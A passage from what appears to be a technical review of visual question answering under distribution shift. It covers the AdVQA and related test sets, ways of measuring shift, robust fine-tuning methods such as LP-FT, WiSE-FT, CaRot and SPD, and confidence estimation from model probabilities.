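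Further training on AdVQA improves accuracy somewhat. When Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned VisualBERT on the 10,000 validation questions, its accuracy on the test questions rose from 32.0% to 39.5%. The accuracy of a similar model, ViLBERT, rose from 32.0% to 38.1%. In the first version, with half as many validation questions, the gains were 4.4 and 5.5 points. Part of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common in AdVQA rather than from better counting or reading. After fine-tuning on AdVQA, a model's score on the test questions also no longer shows how it handles a kind of question it wasn't trained on.

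### What other test sets change

Huang and colleagues tested PaliGemma on ten datasets after ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2. These seven show how much the results depend on the choice of test set:

| Test set | What differs from VQAv2 | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | nothing | 214,354 | 86.3% |
| VQA-CP | how common each answer is, compared with VQA-CP's own training set | 219,928 | 86.2% |
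| VQA-CE | familiar shortcuts lead to wrong answers | 63,298 | 71.7% |
| AdVQA | questions that fooled a model | 10,000 | 49.8% |
| OK-VQA | questions that need outside knowledge | 5,046 | 48.3% |
| TextVQA | questions about text in the image | 5,000 | 42.1% |
| VizWiz | images and questions from blind people | 3,173 | 22.9% |

VQA-CP re-sorts existing VQA questions into new training and test sets, so that answers common for a type of question in one set are rare in the other. It therefore tests shift only for models trained on the VQA-CP training set. PaliGemma was trained on the VQAv2 training set instead, and it scored almost the same on VQA-CP as on VQAv2. It had probably seen some of the VQA-CP test questions in training, because that test set is larger than the VQAv2 validation set and must include questions from elsewhere in the data.

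GQA-OOD has a similar restriction. It changes how common the answers are relative to GQA, a separate dataset of questions that test visual reasoning. PaliGemma scored 67.0% on GQA and 54.0% on GQA-OOD after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on part of GQA. For a model fine-tuned on VQAv2, both datasets are new, so the difference between its scores on them shows only part of the shift.

VQA-CE suits a model fine-tuned on VQAv2. It consists of VQAv2 validation questions for which a shortcut based on words in the question and objects in the image gives the wrong answer. It requires no new photographs or annotators, but its questions overlap with the data researchers often use to train a selector or choose a threshold, so they need to remove the overlap before testing.

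A failure on OK-VQA or TextVQA is easier to explain than one on AdVQA, because OK-VQA and TextVQA each isolate one ability while AdVQA mixes many kinds of difficulty. VizWiz is the closest of these sets to a real application. Sheng and colleagues warn that VQAv2 does not represent the needs of people with visual impairments, since sighted people wrote its questions while looking at ordinary photographs from the web. AdVQA has the same limitation. Someone building an assistant for blind users would learn more from the 3,173 VizWiz questions than from AdVQA, even though VizWiz is smaller.

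Some datasets change images and questions together. VQA-GEN does so to test whether models can generalize to new domains. Adversarial VQA (AVQA), a separate dataset from the same year as AdVQA, was also collected by having people try to fool a model. Its photographs do not come from COCO, however, so a low score could result from unfamiliar images, unfamiliar questions or both.

The names are easy to confuse. A third dataset, ADVQA, contains text-only trivia questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, had people write questions to defeat language models and tested the questions in a live quiz with eight human teams. A search for results "on AdVQA" can return results for any of the three datasets.

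### How far a test set is from the training data

Sorting datasets by what changes does not show how large each change is. Huang and colleagues measure this by comparing embeddings, the vectors that a network uses to represent its inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the VQAv2 training examples through a network and average the vectors in its last layer, which gives one embedding z per example.
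2. Calculate the mean μ of these embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
3. For each test example, calculate the Mahalanobis distance

S(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

4. Average the distances over the test set.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a test example lies 3 units from the mean in both. The first coordinate adds (3/1)² = 9 to the squared distance and the second adds (3/3)² = 1, so the distance is √10, or about 3.2.

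Huang and colleagues calculate separate distances for images, questions and the two together. For the image distance, they hide the question from PaliGemma and average the part of the last layer that represents the image. For the question distance, they hide the image. They also measure distances with networks that process only images or only text.

Distances grew from the near datasets to the far ones, more for questions than for images. VizWiz was the only dataset with a clear image shift. Familiar questions included "What color is the cat?", while distant ones included "What is the name of the knot used on this tie?". Among the individual examples with the largest joint distance, only the question was unusual in 46%, only the image in 10%, and both in 15%. In the remaining 30% or so, only the combination was unusual, a shift that separate checks on images and questions would miss.

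Accuracy tended to fall as distance increased. For PaliGemma after ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation between the two was −0.63 for question distance, −0.74 for image distance and −0.78 for the combined distance. The differences between these correlations mean little because they are based on only about ten datasets. CV-VQA and AdVQA are clear exceptions to the trend. CV-VQA, in which removing an object from the photograph changes the answer, had the smallest distances but an accuracy of only 69.4%. Huang and colleagues suspect its small size or a problem with the data. They class AdVQA as near and OK-VQA as far, but PaliGemma did about as badly on both.

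The distance can be calculated without correct answers, so an operator could measure it on real users' questions before paying anyone to annotate them. A large distance would be a good reason to collect answers and test the model, but a small one would not show that the model is safe to use, because the model can also fail on questions that look familiar.

### Mixing AdVQA with VQAv2

A deployed system will receive ordinary questions along with difficult ones. Dancette and colleagues imitate this by mixing AdVQA with VQAv2. They first discard every AdVQA question whose image also appears in their training data, which leaves 5,008 questions. Then they add randomly chosen VQAv2 test questions, varying how many they add while keeping the AdVQA questions the same.

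| VQAv2 questions added | Share from AdVQA | Accuracy of OFA-Large |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 10% | 74.8% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 67.8% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 62.9% |
| 2,500 | 67% | 57.5% |

OFA-Large, the 470-million-parameter version of OFA, scores 77.8% on VQAv2 alone. Accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, so these figures imply a score of about 48% on AdVQA. For the first mixture, which is 90% VQAv2 and 10% AdVQA, 0.9 × 77.8 + 0.1 × 48 = 74.8.

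In their main experiments, Dancette and colleagues train every model and choose every threshold without any AdVQA questions. This simulates an operator who knows that some unusual questions will arrive but not what they will look like. Wieczorek and colleagues reuse the same data splits, so the two sets of results are broadly comparable.

However, the two papers define the mixing weight α in opposite ways. Dancette and colleagues write

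P = α P(VQAv2) + (1 − α) P(AdVQA),

while Wieczorek and colleagues write

P = α P(AdVQA) + (1 − α) P(VQAv2).

A value of 0.1 therefore means 90% AdVQA questions in the first paper and 10% in the second. Stating the percentage directly avoids this ambiguity.

As AdVQA's share grows, a model inevitably loses some coverage because it gets fewer questions right. Even with perfect abstention, OFA-Large's maximum coverage at very low risk falls from about 78% on VQAv2 to about 58% on the last mixture. Any loss beyond that is due to the model's poor confidence estimates.

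The mixtures also shrink from about 50,000 questions to 7,500. If a system can answer only 2% of the smallest mixture, or 150 questions, a 1% risk limit allows 1.5 mistakes, so one confident error can decide the result. ECE also depends on test set size. Comparing several methods on one mixture is therefore more reliable than tracing small changes in one method across all four.

Nobody knows which mixture is closest to real use. The shares are convenient round numbers, not estimates of how often users ask difficult questions. An operator with a sample of real questions could measure the share of difficult ones and use that instead.

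### Is AdVQA shifted or only harder?

AdVQA and VQAv2 use photographs from the same collection, and their question writers received similar instructions, since the workers who wrote the original VQA questions were also asked to try to stump a smart robot. One could argue that AdVQA just contains the hardest questions of a familiar kind and so cannot show how a model performs on unfamiliar ones.

Dancette and colleagues accept that AdVQA's images are not shifted, but they count it as out-of-distribution because its questions were designed to fall outside the training distribution. They compare it to VQA-CP and VQA-CE, which also reuse familiar images. The data support this classification. Compared with VQAv2, AdVQA has over three times the share of number questions, fewer yes/no questions and many answers that never occur in VQAv2's training set. Its questions are also longer, averaging 7.8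 words instead of 6.3. The gains from further training also suggest that the questions are shifted. VisualBERT had already learned from hundreds of thousands of VQA questions, so another 10,000 of the same kind would probably not have raised its accuracy by 7.5 points.

Selecting only hard questions also shifts the distribution, even if every AdVQA question could have appeared in VQAv2. Because the mix of questions is different, answers given with 0.9 confidence might be right about 90% of the time on VQAv2 but less often on AdVQA.

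The objection still matters in practice, because a hard question that looks ordinary tests a model differently from one that looks strange. Dancette and colleagues also made mixtures of VQAv2 and VizWiz, which allow a direct comparison. They used OFA-Base, the 180-million-parameter version, with the model's own probabilities as confidence and half of the questions from the shifted source:

| Shifted half | Accuracy | Coverage at 5% risk |
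|---|---|---|
| AdVQA | 59.2% | 5.8% |
| VizWiz | 48.1% | 14.6% |

The model got more questions wrong on VizWiz than on AdVQA, yet it could answer over twice as many within the risk limit. Dancette and colleagues explain that VizWiz differs so much from VQAv2 that models can more easily tell the two apart. On AdVQA, models make more of their mistakes with high confidence.

Results on AdVQA may therefore be too pessimistic for a system whose unusual questions come with blurred or badly framed photographs. But a method that detects unfamiliar inputs could do well on VizWiz and still miss the model's mistakes on AdVQA. Testing on both would reveal this, and VizWiz questions and answers are already available.

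### Could newer models have trained on AdVQA?

AdVQA's validation questions and answers have been public since 2021, and many newer models train on large amounts of web data. Unless a developer discloses its training data, outsiders cannot rule out that it included AdVQA. Sung and colleagues point out that adversarial datasets become outdated both when models improve and when models train on them. A high score alone does not show whether a model has improved or has trained on the test questions.

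Models seem to find AdVQA's questions hard even when they have already trained on its images. Sheng and colleagues tested OSCAR and VinVL, two model families whose training data included some of AdVQA's validation images. The large OSCAR scored 92.6% on the VQAv2 questions about these images, probably because it had trained on many of them, but only 31.6% on the AdVQA questions. The large VinVL, the best of the four models tested, scored 37.1% on AdVQA. Overlap becomes a serious problem when a model has seen AdVQA's own questions and answers.

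PaliGemma's scores give some indirect evidence that it had not memorized the AdVQA answers. Huang and colleagues report that it scored 30.5% on AdVQA before fine-tuning and 49.8% after fine-tuning on VQAv2. A model that knew the answers would probably have scored higher before fine-tuning, although an unfamiliar answer format could also have lowered its score. People score 88.5% on the same validation questions, so a model of this size was still far from solving AdVQA.

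Comparing validation and test scores would give stronger evidence, because the public copy has no answers for the test questions. A model that did much better on the validation questions might have memorized them. Only someone with the test answers can make this comparison.

The surest remedy is to write new questions. In Sheng and colleagues' final figures, each question confirmed to fool the model took an average of 203 seconds, so 1,000 of them would take about 56 hours to write, plus the time for checking and for collecting ten answers each. The tester should keep every valid question, including those the model gets right. The full set then shows how accurate the model is when people try to fool it, and whether its confidence is lower when they succeed.

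## Fine-tuning so that accuracy and calibration survive a shift

Developers usually have to fine-tune a vision-language model without any shifted questions to train on. Ordinary fine-tuning makes an image classifier more accurate on photographs like those in its training set, but often less accurate on drawings or unusual photographs. Most remedies were designed for CLIP, and not all of them work for visual question answering.

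CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning by comparing a photograph with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. They then fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and test it on shifted sets. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, ImageNet Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A resembles AdVQA because it consists of photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

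### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for the loss. It divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, the last layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, while linear probing trains only the head. Fine-tuning scored higher on average than linear probing on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower across ten shifted test sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

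Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining produces features that are useful for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the new head starts with random weights and gives wrong answers.
2. Fine-tuning corrects those answers by changing the head and the features together.
3. The features change only in directions in which the training images vary. In other directions, they stay as they were.
4. The head ends up suited to the changed features. An unfamiliar image still produces some of the old ones, so the head misreads them.

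Suppose, for example, that each input has two coordinates and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained extractor computes x₁ + x₂ and the head multiplies this by v, so the network is correct on every input when v = 2. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing finds v = 2, but fine-tuning from v = 0 in very small steps ends with the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂ and v = 1.25. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on all the training data but wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

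Stopping earlier would not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Starting from the head that linear probing found would help, because the network would already make no errors in training, so fine-tuning would leave it unchanged. This is the idea behind LP-FT, which trains the head first and then the whole network.

For two-layer linear networks in general, Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of fine-tuning the squared error L on shifted data satisfies

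√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

The important terms are φ, which measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. If the features are good but the initial head is bad, the right side is positive, so some error is unavoidable. If the initial head is correct, φ is zero and the bound no longer implies any error. The other terms are the number of features k, the size ‖w‖ of the correct weights, the smallest amount σ by which shifted inputs vary in any direction, and the angle θ between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data.

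Several of the theory's predictions held in experiments, even though real networks are not linear. LP-FT averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the theory's conditions failed. With weaker pretrained features, it scored 71% on shifted animal photographs, against 66% for linear probing. On CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the original test set, it scored 92.3%, against 82.7%.

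Direct measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. Fine-tuning moved the features of the familiar animal photographs by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of the shifted ones by 0.0167. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the shifted features moved almost as far. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

The argument may apply to VQA classifiers such as ViLT and BEiT-3, which get a new, randomly initialized answer layer for fine-tuning. It applies less obviously to a generator like PaliGemma, which keeps its pretrained output layer.

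### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT repairs a model after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each fine-tuned weight with its pretrained value:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

Here θ₀ contains the pretrained weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run. The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. With a large version of CLIP, this gave higher accuracy than either original model on every test set:

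| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network no better than chance, so it is surprising that averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights works. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, however, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two models, though Wortsman and colleagues could not fully explain why.

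The method is easier to understand when only the last layer is fine-tuned, because averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is then the same as averaging their outputs. In this setting, the zero-shot model had a larger gap between its top two scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model had a larger gap on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average therefore tended to follow the model that was more accurate on that kind of image.

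Averaging also reduces the harm from a poor choice of training settings. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. A validation set drawn from the training distribution could not have revealed which was better under shift. Similarly, *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP fits its training distribution more closely as fine-tuning continues but gradually loses accuracy on shifted images.

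Later work confirms the gain on ImageNet's shifted sets but suggests it doesn't extend to every new dataset. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), WiSE-FT raised the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch from 60.4% to 66.6% for a smaller CLIP model. On eight other image datasets, it averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, averaging early and late versions of a model to keep the early version's varied answers and the late version's accuracy.

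### Fine-tuning for calibration as well as accuracy

Higher accuracy under shift does not guarantee better calibration. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, measured both for CLIP and proposed a method called CaRot. It minimises

L = L_con + λ₁ ‖WᵀW − I‖² + λ₂ L_SD.

L_con is CLIP's contrastive pretraining loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption rather than the others in the batch. For fine-tuning, the researchers turn class names into captions. The middle term pushes the columns of W, the last matrix of the image encoder, towards being perpendicular and equal in length, so that the encoder's features duplicate each other less.

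L_SD is a self-distillation loss, in which a slowly changing copy of the model serves as a teacher. After each training step, the teacher's weights ψ become aψ + (1 − a)θ, where θ contains the current model's weights and a is a constant close to 1. The loss measures how far the model's matching probabilities differ from the teacher's. Ordinary labels assign the correct match a probability of 1 in every batch, but the teacher can assign a lower probability to the match between a dog image and its caption when the other captions mention cats and wolves than when they mention airplanes. The model therefore learns to be less confident about difficult cases.

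The theoretical argument for CaRot is an upper limit on calibration error under shift:

shifted error ≤ E + d / σ_min + Δ + sampling error.

E is the calibration error on the training distribution, d is the number of features, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix. σ_min is close to zero when some features are nearly combinations of others. Δ is the error of the best single model for both distributions. Oh and colleagues derive the same limit for a measure of classification error, so reducing E and raising σ_min should improve both accuracy and calibration.

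The proof needs strong assumptions, including that each feature has the same distribution on familiar and shifted images. That is unlikely to be true of photographs and sketches. A better reason to take CaRot seriously is its results, averaged here over the five shifted sets:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 58.4% | 0.057 | 0.074 |
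| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5% | 57.5% | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 59.9% | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| FLYP, which uses only the contrastive loss | 82.7% | 59.4% | 0.064 | 0.184 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then WiSE-FT | 82.0% | 62.4% | 0.071 | 0.121 |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 62.6% | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy under shift by less than a point but tripled the ECE. Weight averaging recovered about as much accuracy as CaRot, although its α was chosen as the best for each method rather than fixed in advance. CaRot's main advantage was calibration, but its ECE under shift was still slightly higher than CLIP's before fine-tuning. The gap was larger with ResNet-50, an older and smaller image encoder, where CaRot's ECE was 0.171 and CLIP's was 0.096.

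Almost all of the improvement in calibration came from self-distillation. Adding it to the contrastive loss cut ECE on shifted data from 0.184 to 0.077. Adding only the constraint on W lowered it only to 0.180, and adding both gave 0.079. The experiments therefore support self-distillation much more than the argument about σ_min.

Choosing the strength of the teacher's influence, λ₂, on ImageNet would also have missed the best value for shifted data. ImageNet ECE was lowest at λ₂ = 1, at 0.039, and shifted ECE was 0.100. Raising λ₂ to 2 lowered shifted ECE to 0.078 but raised ImageNet ECE to 0.063. Correcting confidence after training did not always help on shifted data either. Dividing all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen on ImageNet, lowered the shifted ECE of ordinary fine-tuning to 0.126 but raised CaRot's to 0.093.

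### Newer methods for CLIP

*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in CaRot's teacher. As training converges, the teacher's predictions become nearly identical to the model's, and the self-distillation loss stops constraining the model. A teacher frozen at the pretrained weights would avoid this but would also keep the model from fully learning the new task.

TRACER's teacher is instead a weighted average of every state the model has passed through:

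teacherₜ = (1 − ωₜ) teacherₜ₋₁ + ωₜ modelₜ, with ωₜ = κ(τₜ) / Σⱼ κ(τⱼ).

The sum runs over all steps so far, τ is the fraction of training completed, and κ is a U-shaped function that gives most weight to the beginning and end. The pretrained weights therefore keep some influence throughout. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that a linear version of CLIP can still reach the best solution for the new task. They also report better accuracy and calibration under shift for three versions of CLIP. This fits the finding that CaRot's calibration under shift improved as its teacher's influence grew.

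Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns a small set of vectors that act as a prompt. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a calibration method and tests accuracy and ECE on four shifted ImageNet sets. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.020 on the same four sets, compared with 0.039 for zero-shot CLIP and 0.030 for ordinary prompt tuning. So fine-tuning need not worsen calibration, at least when it changes very little of the model. These ECE values are not comparable with CaRot's because the test sets and classes differ.

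### Limiting how far the weights move

Other methods try to preserve what a model learned in pretraining by limiting how far its weights can move. The simplest, L2-SP, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The penalty applies equally to weights that need to change and weights that don't. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if λ is too large, the model underfits, failing to learn even the training task well.

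Projection sets a limit γ on the distance instead. After each step, the new weights become

θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖ / γ).

If a layer's weights are more than a distance γ from their pretrained values, the projection moves them straight back until they are exactly γ away. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. TPGM (Trainable Projected Gradient Method) learns a separate γ for each layer from validation data. FTP (Fast Trainable Projection) saves time by learning each γ from the training data of the previous step.

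Selective Projection Decay (SPD), which Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) introduced in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, restricts only some layers. For each layer, it calculates

c = −gᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where g is the gradient of the training loss. Since training moves the weights in the direction −g, a positive c means that the next step continues the layer's movement away from its starting point. SPD takes this as a sign of consistent progress and leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, the step would partly reverse the earlier movement, and SPD pulls the layer back towards its pretrained weights.

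Directional gradient projection, or DiGraP, comes from Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*. It acts when a training step would take a layer farther from its pretrained weights, and removes some or all of the outward part of that step:

g′ = g − ω [ gᵀ(θ − θ₀) / ‖θ − θ₀‖² ] (θ − θ₀).

The strength ω starts at 0 so that the model can learn freely at first, and training then adjusts it between 0 and 1. DiGraP's published pseudocode reverses the condition given in the paper's text, and only the version in the text limits the distance.

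Suppose training has moved a layer's two weights from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and the next step would add (0.2, −0.1). Projection with γ = 2 brings the layer back to about (2, −0.06). SPD keeps the full step, moving to (3.2, −0.1), because the step continues in the same direction. DiGraP at full strength keeps only the sideways part and moves to (3, −0.1). SPD and DiGraP both aim to preserve pretrained knowledge, but they treat continued outward movement in opposite ways.

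In an image test, the DiGraP researchers trained a network on photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy was 34.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 36.2% with L2-SP, 37.6% with FTP and 38.0% with DiGraP. Linear probing, which freezes the features, reached only 26.6%. Freezing helps only if the features already suit the new images. The researchers also report gains from DiGraP on VQA.

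### What happened in visual question answering

FRAMES-VQA is the broadest comparison of these methods on questions about images. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on the VQAv2 training set for ten epochs (passes through the data). They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so distance-limiting methods limit the size of these additions. They chose each method's settings by VQAv2 validation accuracy, then tested each method on six near and three far datasets.

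| Method | VQAv2 | Near average | Far average | Average of all nine | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 37.2% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% | 62.6% | 49.8% |
| Linear probing | 78.2% | 67.4% | 30.2% | 55.0% | 42.9% |
| LP-FT | 86.0% | 73.4% | 31.2% | 59.3% | 45.7% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 71.4% | 63.3% | 33.9% | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 72.3% | 42.0% | 62.2% | 51.0% |
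| SPD | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.9% | 63.6% | 50.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on every shifted dataset, unlike in the experiments with CLIP. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because PaliGemma keeps the same structure and training loss, while a CLIP classifier often gets a new head and loss. The low scores before fine-tuning also left much more room for improvement.

Those low scores help explain why WiSE-FT failed. Averaging works when the pretrained model does something well that the fine-tuned model no longer does. On VQAv2, the average of the two PaliGemma models scored about halfway between them. A value of α closer to 1 might have done less harm. *LARGO* (2025), which proposes another form of gradient projection, also found no benefit from WiSE-FT or LP-FT with PaliGemma. Accuracy over five shifted datasets, including AdVQA, was 40.8% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 40.2%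 with WiSE-FT, 40.4% with LP-FT and 42.6% with LARGO. These scores are lower than those in FRAMES-VQA partly because *LARGO* counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the most common human answer.

SPD had the best overall average, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.9 points. On AdVQA its lead was 1.1 points, about 110 of the 10,000 questions. Huang and colleagues give one score per method, so a different random seed might change a gap this small. The near average is also an imperfect guide because it includes VQA-CP, which involves almost no shift for this model.

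FTP made a larger difference, but not always for the better. It raised accuracy on TextVQA from 42.1% to 49.1%, which accounts for more than half of its gain on the far datasets. On VQA-CE, where familiar shortcuts fail, it lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 64.1%. Someone who compared methods only on VQAv2 would reject FTP, even though it scored highest on AdVQA and all three far datasets.

Limiting the distance may matter more without LoRA, because LoRA already restricts how much the model can change. With all of PaliGemma's weights fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, average accuracy under shift was 49.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 53.4% with SPD and 53.7% with FTP. These gains are four to five times as large as SPD's gain with LoRA, though the absolute scores need caution because ordinary fine-tuning reached a surprising 95.8% on the VQAv2 sample. With LoRA on LLaVA-7B, SPD again did best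 at 51.3%, compared with 49.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.7% for FTP. SPD is therefore the safer choice of the two for an untested model.

### Question shifts and attention

Huang and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why some methods did better. They measured how strongly each example's joint distance from the training data correlated with its image distance and with its question distance. A correlation of 1 would mean that two distances rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

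| Method | Image and joint distance | Question and joint distance |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Linear probing | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| LP-FT | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| FTP | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| SPD | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Every kind of fine-tuning strengthened the link with the question, which supports their conclusion that unusual wording influences the joint representation more after fine-tuning. They also conclude that more robust methods have weaker correlations, but the table does not support this. Ordinary fine-tuning has a weaker link with the question than SPD or FTP, and FTP's link with the image is as strong as that of LP-FT, which did much worse under shift.

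The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.61 with linear probing, which is puzzling. Linear probing is supposed to train only the output layer, and the researchers took their representations from just before that layer, so the correlation should not have changed. Either the training changed more of the network than the description implies, or the correlation can change for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

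Their other analysis concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. For the question tokens, they divided attention to the question by attention to the image. With ordinary fine-tuning, this ratio was 1.90 for examples close to the training data and 1.42 for distant ones, so the image's share of attention rose from roughly 34% to 41%.

Huang and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the model answers familiar questions from their wording without making much use of the image. That is plausible, but a question about a brand name or a small sign may just require more attention to the image. The same change occurred before fine-tuning, when the ratio fell from 2.37 to 1.93, so fine-tuning cannot be its only cause. The distant group also seems to have been small, because the ratios for all examples are almost identical to those for the close group.

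They suggest that robust models keep more attention within the image and within the question. FTP had the highest ratio for question tokens, but SPD's ratio was nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning's, and LP-FT had a high ratio but poor results. With so few methods compared, many internal measurements would match the accuracy of one or two of them by chance.

Correlations like these can suggest what to test next but cannot show what makes a model robust. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) rightly calls changes in attention a "structural correlate" of changes in performance. To test whether attention affects robustness, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty that keeps attention close to its pretrained pattern. If it does, the models trained with the penalty should differ from the others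 in accuracy under shift.

### The missing measurements of confidence

FRAMES-VQA and LARGO's comparison on VQA report only accuracy. These experiments therefore do not show whether LP-FT, WiSE-FT, FTP, SPD or LARGO makes a fine-tuned VQA model better calibrated or better at choosing which questions to answer. CaRot, TRACER and M-PFT have calibration results, but for CLIP image classifiers. Wieczorek and colleagues did measure both calibration and selective prediction on VQA for variational fine-tuning, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight.

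The CLIP results are a poor basis for predicting how these methods would affect a VQA model. LP-FT and FLYP were both more accurate under shift than zero-shot CLIP, but their ECE was about 2 and 2.5 times as high, respectively. Good calibration also wouldn't guarantee good selective prediction, which depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Weight averaging reduced ECE for CLIP, so WiSE-FT might improve a VQA model's calibration while lowering its accuracy.

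Ordinary fine-tuning, SPD and FTP would be good to compare first, since their AdVQA accuracies are within 1.2 points of each other. A tester could save the probability of each answer and calculate ECE and coverage at 1% risk on the same mixture of VQAv2 and AdVQA questions. FTP's lower VQAv2 accuracy would put it at a disadvantage on the mixture, so the tester should also report each model's AUROC on AdVQA alone. Because the models are nearly equally accurate there, a clear difference in AUROC would suggest that limiting the distance from the pretrained weights had changed how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

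## Taking confidence from the model's own probabilities

Every VQA model scores possible answers in order to choose one, and the probability it gives to its choice can serve as its confidence. Researchers call this MaxProb, short for maximum probability. It needs no further training and almost no extra computation, so a method that needs more of either is worth using only if it performs better.

### MaxProb for classifiers and generators

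For a classifier, MaxProb is

g(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x),

where fₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to answer k. Wieczorek and colleagues take it from the sigmoid outputs of ViLT and BEiT-3. They found that it consistently worked better than predictive entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers. Whitehead and colleagues also trained their classifiers with sigmoids, but they applied a softmax at test time.

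The choice between sigmoid and softmax matters when several answers are acceptable. Suppose the sigmoids give "white" 0.95, "off-white" 0.9 and "tan" 0.6 for the sofa in the earlier example, so MaxProb is 0.95. A softmax over the same three logits (the raw scores that go into the sigmoids) produces probabilities that sum to 1, which leaves "white" with 0.64. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would then abstain on a question it can answer. Whitehead and colleagues suspect that this happened with a question about the weather, where people described the same sky as "sunny", "nice" and "clear".

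A generator gives a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole answer is their product:

P(y | image, question) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, image, question).

Dancette and colleagues use this product of token probabilities as MaxProb for OFA. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.8, while a three-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for each token has a confidence of about 0.73. A threshold of 0.75 would accept the short answer and reject the long one, although every token in the long one had a higher probability.

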